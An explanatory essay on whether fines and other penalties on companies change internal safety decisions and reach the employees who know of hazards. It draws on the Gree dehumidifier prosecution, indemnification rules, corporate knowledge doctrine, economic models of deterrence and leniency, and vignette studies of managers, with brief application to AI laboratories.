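# Whether corporate penalties change internal decisions and reach the people who know about safety risks

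## Company penalties, personal liability and the people who know about safety risks

A corporate penalty is a fine, civil penalty, criminal sentence or court order that the state imposes on a company as a legal person. Governments use such penalties partly for deterrence, which means reducing harmful conduct through the prospect of a penalty. The company pays the fine, but the people who read its test reports and listen to complaints may barely feel the effect. These people hold the safety knowledge, meaning what is known about the hazards of the company's products or operations. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied how much a penalty on the company changes these people's decisions, and which other rules affect them more directly. Legislators now face the same questions about companies that build AI systems.

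Suppose an engineer at an appliance maker finds that a new heater can catch fire. She tells her manager, who has a launch date to meet and decides to ship it. Some of the heaters catch fire, and four years later a regulator fines the company. By then the manager has taken a better job elsewhere, and the fine is borne by current shareholders who never heard of the test.

Something similar happened at Gree USA, the American subsidiary of a Chinese appliance company, which sold dehumidifiers that could catch fire. CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers* reports that, according to prosecutors, executives Charley Loh and Simon Chu received multiple reports of the defect in September 2012 but kept selling the machines for at least six months before telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator for household goods. Prosecutors linked the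 machines to more than 450 fires. The Justice Department's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers* reports that the company pleaded guilty and received a $500,000 criminal fine, as part of a $91 million resolution with three Gree companies. In June 2025, almost thirteen years after the first warnings, a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38, and fined them $12,000 and $5,000 respectively. The Justice Department described it as the first criminal case against executives for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Both men appealed, according to the law firm Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

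Gree was an unusually easy case, though. Loh was chief executive, Chu was chief administrative officer, and both owned part of the company. Courthouse News reported that the judge said there was no doubt they knew of the danger from complaints and tests. So the same two men knew about the danger, made the decision and bore part of the company's loss. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because, in a large company, three different groups of people do these things.

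### Penalties on companies and who pays them

The state and the courts can make a company pay in several ways. Damages compensate people who suffered harm, so they are not strictly penalties, but the company pays them from the same funds as penalties.

| Measure | How it works | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | A court sets it after a conviction or guilty plea | The company, and through it the shareholders |
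| Civil penalty | A regulator or court imposes it without a criminal conviction, usually on a lower standard of proof | The company and its shareholders |
| Damages | A court awards them to the people harmed | The company and its liability insurers |
| Criminal conviction | The company acquires a criminal record, which can cost it licences or government contracts | Shareholders, and staff whose jobs depend on those contracts |
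| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions for a set time | The company, and the staff who must carry out the conditions |
| Court order | A court requires a recall, a new procedure or an outside monitor | The company, and the managers whose work changes |

The last column shows only who bears the cost first. If a company can raise its prices, customers pay part of the fine, although raising prices is hard when competitors have no fine to recover. If it cuts bonuses or jobs, the cost falls on staff, including many who had nothing to do with the offence. Shareholders who sold before the news came out avoid the loss, which falls on the people who bought their shares. How a particular fine is divided among these groups has to be established from evidence, because it can't be worked out from the size of the fine.

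Unlike a payment, court orders and the conditions of deferred prosecution agreements can specify what people inside the company must do. They can also be imposed without charges against any individual. Mihailis Diamantis's *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) cites General Motors. After investigating for over a year, prosecutors reached an agreement in 2015 in which the carmaker admitted hiding fatal flaws in its ignition switches and forfeited $900 million. Critics wanted individuals charged as well, and the prosecutor answered that "criminal intent can be hard to prove". In 2010, a court similarly heard in a case against Barclays Bank that prosecutors could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt against any individual.

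### Personal liability, and how companies and insurers absorb it

Personal liability is the legal responsibility of an individual director, manager or employee. A person can be liable for an event alongside the company, as happened at Gree, or alone. Personal liability usually requires proof of what the person did or knew, although some regulatory laws also make managers liable for merely tolerating a violation. Directors and officers of companies incorporated in Delaware, the legal home of many large American firms, also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting risks and act on its warnings.

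A company can sometimes pay a penalty imposed on one of its directors or employees. This is called indemnification, and it can cover legal costs, damages and fines. In suits by outsiders, the Delaware Code lets a company pay all of these if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or at least not opposed to, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A conviction alone does not create a presumption that the person failed this test. When the suit is on the company's own behalf, for instance when shareholders sue directors for harming the company, the company can pay legal expenses but not the judgment, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*. Otherwise, the company would be paying damages to itself.

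A company may pay a director's legal costs as they arise, in return for a promise to repay the money if the director turns out not to be entitled to it. A manager who knowingly hid a defect might well fail the good-faith test in the end, but only after the company had paid for years of legal defence.

The statute also gives directors and officers who win the case a right to reimbursement of their legal expenses, but only permits the company to reimburse other employees who win. The engineer in the example therefore has a weaker statutory position than the board members she was trying to warn, although general agency law can give an employee a separate claim.

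Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can also cover individuals' losses. *What is D&O Insurance?* (2022), a guide by the insurer Allianz, describes three parts of a typical policy for a listed company. "Side A" pays the individual directly for losses the company does not indemnify, "Side B" reimburses the company for what it has paid on the individual's behalf, and "Side C" covers the company itself when investors sue over its shares or bonds. Side A usually applies when the company is insolvent or the law forbids it to pay, according to *D&O Insurance* by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

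Allianz lists intentional crimes, and fines that the law makes uninsurable, among the standard exclusions from this cover. The law firm Skadden notes in *Insurance Considerations for Directors and Officers of Delaware Entities* (2021) that Delaware also forbids indemnification for acts in bad faith. But the Delaware Code lets a company buy insurance for liabilities that it could not lawfully indemnify. If the insurer is a subsidiary of the company, the code requires the policy to exclude deliberate crime and knowing violations of law, but this exclusion applies only after a final court ruling that no one can appeal, so a settlement does not trigger it.

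Nobody can insure against a prison sentence or the loss of a career, so the $12,000 fine was the least important part of Loh's punishment. This is a reason to be wary of comparing personal and corporate penalties in dollars alone.

### Who holds safety knowledge

At an ordinary manufacturer, the first people to see a hazard are usually engineers, testers and the staff who handle complaints. Middle managers see summaries of their findings, executives see summaries of those summaries, and directors see whatever reaches the board papers. Each level has more authority but less detail, so the person who understands the hazard best often lacks the authority to stop the product.

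An AI laboratory has similar layers, with different jobs at the bottom. Researchers see how a model behaves during training, testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour before release, and security staff see attempted thefts and misuse. Outside evaluators may also learn about the model by examining it under contract, though they are not employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California enacted its frontier AI law SB 53, gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, after some effort to get round its refusals, it gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The employee who ran those tests would know about the risk, but California's general whistleblower statute at the time would not have protected her for reporting it unless the company had also broken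 a law.

Outsiders have less evidence about hazards in frontier AI than they had about the dehumidifiers. Dehumidifier fires left burnt houses and angry customers, whose complaints helped to force the Gree recall, whereas a worrying test result before an AI model's release is recorded on a company server. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the public lacks information about laboratories' safety practices and pre-deployment testing, and recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators to help obtain it. Until such measures work, outsiders depend heavily on what insiders choose, or dare, to tell them about a hazard.

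### How courts decide what a company "knew"

Many regulatory offences require no proof of knowledge. For those that do, legislatures and courts must choose whose knowledge counts as the company's, because a company has no mind of its own.

American federal courts normally treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's. If an employee or agent of any rank commits an offence with the required state of mind, within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, the company commits it too. The Supreme Court established this in 1909, as Connor Elliott recounts in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. A Consumer Product Safety Commission rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the idea directly to product safety: a firm has obtained reportable information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its significance. A companion rule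 normally allows at most five working days for that information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.

Imputation is hard to apply when one person knows and another acts. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a company in which employee A certifies to the government that no conflict of interest exists, while employee B knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, although no employee lied. The same problem arises in the heater example if the engineer's warning never reaches the manager.

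Some courts have filled the gap by adding up what several employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), about a customer who kept individual transactions just under $10,000, the level at which banks had to file a report. The judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then the bank knew them all, and the appeal court approved. But Nyquist and her co-authors argue that the conviction did not really depend on that reasoning. The court also had evidence that one head teller knew the transactions were reportable and chose not to file because the man was "a good customer".

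Later courts have mostly refused to go further and find guilty *intent* by combining what several innocent employees knew or did. When Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, was prosecuted for violating pipeline safety law, prosecutors told the grand jury that it could consider all the employees' actions together, and the judge let the indictment stand. At trial, however, he instructed the jury that it had to find that a particular employee had acted wilfully. Justice Department officials said in December 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge spread across an organisation. Nyquist and colleagues, who are corporate defence lawyers, welcome the change. Elliott reads the case law as showing that most federal appeal courts have adopted the collective knowledge doctrine, but he agrees that courts rarely use it.

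Neither reading leaves companies free to keep departments uninformed. Courts are reluctant to protect a company that deliberately splits up information so that nobody has all of it, though the intent can be hard to prove. Elliott would ask whether management built a system able to collect the information that the law required, which avoids treating the tellers' separate knowledge as if one person held it. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that the law applies a single doctrine to companies of every size and industry, although knowledge works differently in small and large firms.

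Under British law, a company was traditionally guilty of an offence requiring a state of mind only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed it, and few people in a big organisation qualified. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes from December 2023, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, extends the change to all offences. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too, and the section provides no defence for having good compliance procedures. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The head of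 a laboratory's model development could well meet that definition, but a tester would not.

The choice of rule affects what people have reason to tell each other. The company gains no legal protection from the engineer's silence if her knowledge counts as the company's, but if only senior managers' knowledge counts, the company may be legally safer when she doesn't pass a warning on to them.

### The penalty chain and the warning chain

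A corporate penalty can prevent harm only if the company expects that a regulator may discover the violation and impose a penalty large enough to matter. The penalty must then affect the managers who make safety decisions, through their bonuses, their promotion or the risk of losing their jobs, and they must foresee all this when they decide whether to ship. This penalty chain can break at any step. Violations may go undetected, the profit may exceed the fine, the manager may leave before the fine arrives, or the bonus may depend only on the launch date.

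The warning chain carries information in the other direction, from the person who notices a hazard to a manager, an executive, the board and, where the law requires it, the regulator. An internal reporting channel, such as a hotline, lets people bypass a manager who will not listen. A whistleblower, a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation they work for or with, may use that channel or report outside the organisation. The chain breaks when a manager softens the warning or doesn't pass it on, when a nondisclosure agreement keeps an employee quiet, or when people expect retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm) for speaking up.

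At Gree, the reports reached the two most senior people in the American company, who then kept them from the regulator for at least six months. A better hotline would have done little there, because the people at the top already knew. A prison sentence might deter other executives in that position, but it would do nothing for a company where the test result never left the laboratory.

Personal liability can also discourage managers from learning about safety risks. If a manager becomes liable for what she knows, a written warning puts her at personal risk, and she may prefer not to receive it. Choosing not to learn or record something in order to avoid responsibility for it is called strategic ignorance. Because of it, a heavier penalty could in principle leave a company with less information about its own hazards.

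## What economic models predict when a company is fined

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modelled an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against its expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. The law professor Coffee applied this rule to companies in *No Soul to Damn* (1981), and the following example uses his numbers. Suppose the heater maker expects to earn $1 million by shipping the faulty heater, and there is a 25% chance that a regulator will catch and fine it. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $250,000, so shipping is still profitable. The fine has to exceed $4 million before the company expects to lose money.

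By the same arithmetic, a regulator can halve its inspections, double its fines and leave the expected penalty unchanged. This saves money because fines cost much less to collect than inspectors cost to employ. In theory, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, but this works only if the offenders can pay.

### Fines that are too large to pay or too awkward to impose

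Coffee's second example is a company worth $10 million that can again gain $1 million by breaking the law but has only an 8% chance of getting caught. To deter it, the fine must reach $12.5 million ($1 million divided by 0.08), which is more than the company has. Fines above $10 million add no deterrence because the company has nothing more to lose. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. The state can still threaten a person who can't pay with prison, but it can't imprison a company. The company could borrow the money or pay in instalments, but Coffee doubted that banks would lend to a newly convicted company, and a fine spread over many years costs less in today's money.

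The trap matters most when detection is rare. Coffee had no measured detection rates, but he argued that safety offences should be easier to hide than price-fixing, the offence economists had mostly studied. A price-fixing cartel involves several companies and many people who might talk, whereas a safety violation can stay inside one company, and customers may never learn what made them ill.

Companies with billions in assets can pay almost any fine, but the law may not allow a large one. In 2018, power lines owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility from the pipeline case, started a wildfire. The company pleaded guilty to more than 80 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid $3.4 million, the legal maximum (Harrison, 2025, *When "Good" Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior*). Even where the law allows a larger fine, officials may worry that it will put innocent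 employees out of work.

The analysis so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker, which Coffee thought was a poor description of a large one. He described head offices that demand 15% more profit from a division and let its manager decide how to achieve it. Suppose a 40% risk of detection would deter the company as a whole from breaking a rule. The manager may still break it if obeying gives him a 50% chance of losing his job for missing the profit target, because dismissal would hurt him far more than a fine on his employer.

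Economists argued that a company facing a large enough fine has good reason to watch its managers and punish those who put it at risk. Coffee replied that managers can hide violations from their employer as well as from the state, and that a company too poor to pay the proper fine has little reason to watch its managers closely.

### When employees need penalties of their own

A company is also limited in how severely it can punish its staff. It can dismiss people or withhold their bonuses, but it can't send them to prison. If a plant operator can cause $50 million of damage and the worst his employer can do is end a job worth $200,000 to him, that threat may be too weak to deter him, however large the company's fine.

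In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that state penalties on employees make society better off when employers have limited power to punish, according to Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Polinsky and Shavell also proposed that the company face strict liability, meaning that it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while employees face penalties only for negligence. If careful companies paid nothing, the price of a dangerous product would exclude the harm that occurs even when everyone is careful, and companies would sell too much of it.

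A company could make staff more afraid of dismissal by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere. Arlen and Kraakman point out that this is expensive, because the company must also pay the extra to everyone who would have behaved well anyway. Higher pay also fails to deter Coffee's manager, who expects to lose his job if he *obeys* the law.

Penalties on employees can't simply replace penalties on the company. Few employees could pay for the harm that a company's products can do, prison is costly for the state, and an employer can often identify the culprit more cheaply than a prosecutor can. For accidents, the company may pay its employees' fines indirectly, because people want higher wages for a job in which an honest mistake could ruin them. Arlen and Kraakman don't expect wages to rise in this way for deliberate wrongs that the company doesn't want, since employees can avoid those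 penalties by behaving properly.

### How a fine can discourage a company from looking

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that under strict liability, fines can lead companies to police their own staff less, although the case for fining companies rests heavily on the idea that they will police them more. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, which reduces the company's expected fines, but it also uncovers more of the violations that still happen, which increases those fines.

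Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company that has many employees who might break the law. Without monitoring, five of them do, and the state has a one in five chance of detecting each wrong, so the company expects to pay one fine (5 × 1/5). With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines (3 × 1/2) plus the cost of monitoring, so it is worse off for having prevented two of the five wrongs.

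Raising the fine gives the company more reason not to monitor. Monitoring adds $500,000 to its expected fines when the fine is $1 million per detected wrong, and $5 million when the fine is $10 million.

A company that monitors its staff may not be able to keep the results to itself. American prosecutors can demand corporate records, companies have no constitutional right to withhold them as self-incriminating, and employees may report what they have seen. In its case against the investment firm Princeton Newport, the government used the firm's own documents and recordings of its traders' phone calls.

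The result depends on the numbers assumed. Arlen and Kraakman also consider monitoring that cuts the wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection only to one in three. The expected number of fines then falls from one to two-thirds, so the company has some reason to monitor, but too little. If each fine is three times the harm of one wrong, to allow for the one-in-three chance of detection, monitoring saves the company an amount equal to the harm of one wrong, although it prevents three.

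Their argument is about misconduct by employees and only partly applies to product hazards. If the heater maker tests before launch, it can fix the fault and avoid both the fires and the fine, so it has a strong reason to test. But once 100,000 heaters are in people's homes, an investigation may mainly produce evidence of what the company has already done. The company should then have a stronger motive for strategic ignorance, even if no manager is personally at risk.

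Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is two levels of fine, a high one for companies that don't monitor and report, and a lower one for companies that do. Suppose, in their first example, that each wrong does $1 million of harm and monitoring costs $500,000. A company that monitors and reports pays $2 million per detected wrong, which is the harm divided by the one-in-two probability of detection. Its expected fines are $3 million, equal to the harm done by the three remaining wrongs, and its total cost including monitoring is $3.5 million. If a company that doesn't monitor pays $5 million per detected wrong, its expected fines are $5 million, so monitoring costs less.

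Arlen and Kraakman keep the lower fine substantial because a company that could escape all liability by monitoring would have no financial reason to prevent the remaining wrongs in other ways, such as changing how it pays its staff.

A duty to monitor also makes the company's warnings to its own staff more believable. A broker can't tell whether anyone listens to the recordings of his calls, but he may know that his employer will pay a higher fine if nobody does.

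The remedy's weakness is that courts must decide what counts as good monitoring. If they set the standard too low, companies will monitor too little, and an unclear standard leads to both too little monitoring and too much. Since 1991, the federal sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies that make compliance efforts, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines still gave companies poor incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

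### When misconduct pays even after the fine

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy needs a state that is able and willing to set high fines. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, assume that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable, and ask how a company run for its shareholders will respond. In the version of May 2026, a company divides its resources between a good activity, *g*, and misconduct, *m*, which together can't exceed 1. In their numerical example:

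- Profit = 4√g + 3√m − fine
- Manager's pay = salary + share × profit
- Harm to society = 15√m

The square roots mean that each additional unit of an activity brings in less than the one before. The manager chooses *g* and *m*, but his effort reduces his payoff by 0.01 for each unit of resources he puts to work, so he would do nothing if he received only a salary. Courts wouldn't enforce a contract that openly rewards misconduct, so the company can only choose his share of the total profit.

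With no fine, the company earns the most by putting 0.64 of its resources into the good activity and 0.36 into misconduct. At that split, a little more of either would add the same amount to profit. A 0.4% share is enough to make the manager choose it. Profit is 5, including 1.8 from misconduct, and the harm to society is 15 × 0.6 = 9.

The state then imposes a fine of 0.4√m, which lowers the return on misconduct from 3 to 2.6. For simplicity, the model assumes that detection is certain, but the same results hold for a larger fine with a lower probability of detection.

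| Case | Manager's share | Good activity | Misconduct | Profit after fine | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Fine, pay unchanged | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 4.53 | 7.65 |
| Fine, pay adjusted | 0.42% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.77 | 8.17 |

If the manager's contract stays the same, misconduct earns him less, so he puts less effort into it and harm falls to 7.65. (This appears to be a small error, since the paper's own formulas give 7.80.) But some of the company's resources then go unused, so the company raises his share to 0.42%. He works harder at both activities, and harm rises to 8.17. The change in pay cancels 30% to 40% of the reduction in harm, depending on which figure is right.

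A board could produce the same result without thinking about the fine, if it noticed its chief executive slackening and improved his bonus. The fine still helps, since 8.17 is less than 9, and a fine of 3√m or more would end the misconduct. The model therefore gives no reason to abolish fines, but it suggests that studies which hold managers' pay constant will overstate what a modest fine achieves.

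A fixed fine works differently, because a stricter rule can increase harm. Suppose the company pays 0.25 whenever misconduct exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, the company complies, because staying just below it reduces profit from 5 to about 4.92, while paying the fine would leave 4.75. Harm falls to about 6.7. If the state lowers the threshold to 0.05, complying would reduce profit to about 4.57, so the company pays the fine instead. It then has no reason to limit misconduct, which returns to 0.36, and harm returns to 9. In this example, this happens once the threshold falls below about 0.10. The stricter rule would work if the state also raised the fine above 0.43, the profit the company gives up by complying.

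When a fine is based on the harm done, making a harmful product safer can increase total harm if the company then sells enough of it. Suppose the fine is 15% of the harm, and the company can make its misconduct 20% less harmful at no cost. It will do so to reduce the fine, but the misconduct then becomes more profitable, so the company does more of it. By the paper's formulas, total harm rises from about 2.8 to 3.4, which is still far below the 9 that results with no fine.

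### Fines on the manager

A manager with a 0.4% share bears 0.4% of a fine on the company but all of a fine on himself. In the example he earns 0.02, so a personal fine of 0.04 for exceeding the 0.05 threshold is twice his pay. To get him to break the rule anyway, the company would have to raise his share to almost 9.3%. That would cost shareholders about 0.44, more than the 0.25 fine the company was willing to pay in the same situation. By the paper's formulas, shareholders would do very slightly better to let him obey the law.

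But the company can pay his fine for him, which is much cheaper. For 0.04 it gets the full amount of misconduct back, and the personal fine becomes a small corporate one. Admati and colleagues therefore doubt that fines on managers achieve much where indemnification and insurance are common. In this part of the model, they assume that the manager's fine is fully covered and leave aside Delaware's good-faith test. They think criminal convictions of individual leaders may be the most powerful deterrent, because it is harder for a company to shield someone from a conviction, but they note that prosecutors often fail to obtain them.

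### Discounts for companies that report themselves

To study leniency, Admati and colleagues model misconduct that can continue over many periods, with a 40% chance of detection in each. Once the company reports itself or the state catches it, it must stop and pay a fine on all its accumulated profits from the misconduct. Self-reporting earns a discount. The return on misconduct is 3, so even the highest fine rate below is too low to make misconduct unprofitable.

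| Fine rate | Harm with no discount | Harm with 50% discount | Harm with 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

At a fine rate of 2, a 50% discount leads the company to report itself at the start of the third period if the state hasn't caught it by then. This shortens the misconduct, but total harm rises because the company knows from the beginning that it can report and pay less, so it chooses a higher level of misconduct in each period (0.159 instead of 0.059). At the two lower rates, the fine restrains the company so little that halving it hardly raises its level of misconduct, and total harm falls slightly because the misconduct ends sooner. If the opportunity for misconduct comes only once, a discount can never reduce harm in this model, because there is no later misconduct to prevent.

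Pfleiderer explained the idea to Harrison by comparing it to cheating on taxes. If people could confess and pay a fine smaller than the tax they owed, more of them would cheat, even if the authorities learned of more cases.

Discounts for compliance programmes have similar effects. In one example, also with a fine rate of 2, the company accepts a programme that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% per period, in return for 40% off any fine. The expected duration of the misconduct falls by a third, but harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the law required the same programme without the discount, harm would fall to 5.1. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, therefore recommends mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and audited reporting duties, which can increase detection without making misconduct more profitable. It also describes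 a programme at the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan under which companies that report financial crimes and cooperate can avoid any financial penalty, even if the press has already exposed the misconduct.

Arlen and Kraakman propose lower fines for companies that monitor and report, while Admati and colleagues warn that such rewards can backfire. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the size of the fine. In Arlen and Kraakman's scheme, even the reduced fine covers the harm after allowing for the chance of escaping detection, and companies that don't monitor pay more. In Admati and colleagues' 2026 model, the ordinary fine is already too low, and the discount lowers it further.

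The two models also make different assumptions about what the company wants and knows. In Arlen's model, employees commit wrongs that the company may not know about or benefit from, so a lower fine gives it a reason to find out. In the 2026 model, the company chose its misconduct and knows exactly how much there is, so a discount can only get it to confess. An engineer who falsifies a test to protect his own bonus fits Arlen's model better, while executives who keep selling a product after repeated reports of fires, as at Gree, are closer to the 2026 model.

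Together, the models suggest that discounting a fine is dangerous if the misconduct would have been worthwhile for a company that expected the discount from the start, unless fines are so low that they deter almost nothing. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee takes a similar position, arguing that prosecutors should give leniency only for objective conduct that generates deterrence.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that leniency can also save the state money, because the state doesn't have to investigate companies that confess. Admati and colleagues leave enforcement costs out of their model. They accept that any savings should count, but want them weighed against the additional harm.

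### What the 2026 model leaves out

The model uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates from real companies. Whether a discount helps or hurts depends on the fine rate, so the model can't predict whether a particular leniency policy will help, and Admati and colleagues doubt that policymakers know enough to predict it either. Some companies offend again after paying a penalty, which fits the model but also fits Coffee's picture of a head office that doesn't control its divisions.

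The model also has only one manager, whose pay rises and falls with profit after the fine. A real manager who expects to leave before the company is fined might ignore even a fine large enough to wipe out the profit from misconduct. Admati and colleagues acknowledge that large companies have many layers of decision-makers, and cite the fake accounts scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, where leaders set aggressive incentives and low-level employees committed the misconduct.

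The model also assumes that the company knows the misconduct is profitable. But the heater maker has to guess how many heaters will catch fire, how likely a regulator is to trace the fires to the fault, and how large the fine will be. A manager who wrongly believes the heater is safe isn't making Becker's calculation, and a larger fine will change his decision only if it leads someone to correct him.

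In this model, the one person who makes the company's decisions already knows everything, so he doesn't depend on warnings from employees. A fine can change how much misconduct he chooses, but not whether he hears about a hazard. Arlen's argument suggests that a badly designed fine could do the most damage by making managers less likely to hear about hazards.

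## Experiments on how penalties affect decisions and the wish not to know

Experiments can test whether people respond to penalties as the economic models assume, and whether they want to know about the harm they cause. Researchers can control what participants know and stand to lose, but they can't ask managers to ship a dangerous product. So they either describe an offence and ask people what they would do, or let people cause a much smaller harm, such as keeping a few dollars that should go to a stranger.

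### What managers say they would do

In a vignette study, people read a short story about a manager who breaks a rule, then rate how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers vary details of the story at random to see which ones change the answers.

Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson used such stories in 1996 to study four kinds of corporate crime. When people had strong moral objections to an offence, what they expected to gain or lose made almost no difference to their willingness to commit it. People with weaker objections were less willing to offend when they faced legal penalties or informal ones, such as losing other people's respect. Becker's arithmetic therefore seems to describe managers with weaker objections much better than those with strong ones.

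In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013), Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues gave 161 people stories about Lee, a manager at a fictional company. In one, the company ignores an order from an environmental agency. In the other, it discharges toxins into a local waterway at 200% above the permitted level. The researchers varied whether Lee gave the instruction or received it, how well the industry was doing, and whether the company had a hotline, audits or ethics training. They also varied whether the company had fired an earlier offender, reprimanded him or done nothing.

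Seventy participants worked at two large manufacturers, one in steel and one in pulp and paper. The other 91 came from a mailing list of people who make environmental decisions, and most of them were executives. In 70.5% of the 237 answers, the participant reported no chance of acting like Lee. The figure was 82% for answers about the toxins and 57.5% for answers about the ignored order. Still, 61 of the 161 participants, more than a third, admitted some chance of offending.

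The researchers asked participants how likely it was that they would be arrested or personally sued, and how much of a problem that would be. They didn't vary the legal penalties. People who rated these penalties one standard deviation higher had 43% lower odds of being willing to offend, after allowing for other factors. The reduction was 51% for informal penalties, which were losing a job, future job prospects or the respect of business associates. Each additional point, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how much the offence would help the participant's career raised the odds by 22%.

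These figures are correlations. People's attitude to the offence may shape their view of the penalty, since someone who would never discharge toxins may also imagine that the consequences would be terrible. The details that the researchers varied at random give better evidence about cause and effect, but none of them, including the hotline, the audits and the dismissal of an earlier offender, had a statistically significant effect in the full analysis. The study was too small to show that these measures don't work. Only about 12% of the stories mentioned a hotline, and a reprimand for an earlier offender cut the estimated odds almost in half, although chance could explain that result.

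Participants also expected harsher penalties for acts they thought more dangerous to people or wildlife. This perceived danger predicted their answers, but it no longer did after the researchers controlled for expected penalties. A manager who underestimates a hazard may therefore underestimate the penalty too.

### Penalties on the company and on the manager

Simpson and colleagues also asked about penalties on the company. When they tested the two kinds separately, personal penalties predicted the answers more strongly and consistently. But people who expected severe penalties for themselves mostly expected them for the company as well. When both were included in the analysis, neither had a significant effect, so they dropped company penalties from it. The results are therefore only weak evidence that personal penalties matter more than company penalties.

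In *EU Corporate Fines Hit the Wrong and Fail their Purpose*, a legal case for shareholders' rights, the corporate lawyer Reuter makes a much stronger claim against company fines. He argues that factors unrelated to these fines drive managers who break the law, while shareholders bear the cost. The vignette study can't support his claim because it could not separate the effect of company fines from that of personal ones.

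The study's two groups answered rather differently. The table shows how the odds that a participant was willing to offend changed when they rated a penalty one standard deviation higher, or the career benefit one point higher.

| Higher rating of | People at two large manufacturers | People from the mailing list |
|---|---|---|
| Personal legal penalties | 49% lower | 10% lower (not significant) |
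| Informal penalties | 35% lower (not significant) | 63% lower |
| Career benefit | 48% higher | 10% higher (not significant) |

About three quarters of the people at the manufacturers were middle managers, like the divisional manager in Coffee's account who fears missing his profit target. Career benefits and the threat of personal prosecution mattered most in this group. The mailing list reached much smaller organisations, with an average of 14 employees among the respondents the researchers checked. The contrast between the two groups is only suggestive, because the researchers got data from only two of the 48 companies they approached.

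The prospect of promotion may also weaken the effect of social pressure. Among people who saw no career benefit in the offence, the estimated chance that they would be willing to commit it fell from 31% to 6% as informal penalties rose from low to high. Among people who rated the career benefit at 5 out of 10, it fell only from 47% to 30%. The result was borderline, but it fits the researchers' suggestion that companies should reward managers for compliance as well as profit.

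Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, found that legal threats had no direct effect. Their 78 participants included managers from a large consumer goods company and business students, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?*, and they responded to stories about price-fixing, pollution and bribery. Three things predicted their answers: how wrong the act seemed, what they expected to suffer if people linked them to it but no legal action followed, and obedience to authority. The legal threat seemed to work indirectly, by changing the first two. If so, a law could influence a manager who never thinks about the probability of a fine, because it affects what he and his colleagues consider acceptable.

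### Whether the answers predict conduct

People may say they would obey the law because it makes them look better. If everyone exaggerates their obedience equally, the studies underestimate offending but can still show which factors matter. The bigger problem is that a vignette presents the decision as a violation and then asks about arrest and lawsuits. At work, the manager of the heater project sees a test report, a launch date and perhaps an engineer who isn't completely sure, and he may not think he is deciding whether to break the law.

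In interviews for *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, managers generally did not think about deterrence when they described ethical choices at work. When they did, they thought of offences such as embezzlement, bribery and theft by employees, rather than offences committed for the company. If that is typical, asking people to rate penalties makes those penalties seem more important than they are in everyday work.

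In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested whether chief executives weigh costs and benefits as economists suppose. If they do, deterrence should work better on those who own the business and on those who say they think more about sanctions. Braithwaite and Makkai found no significant difference for either group. Deterrence also didn't work better where compliance was cheap.

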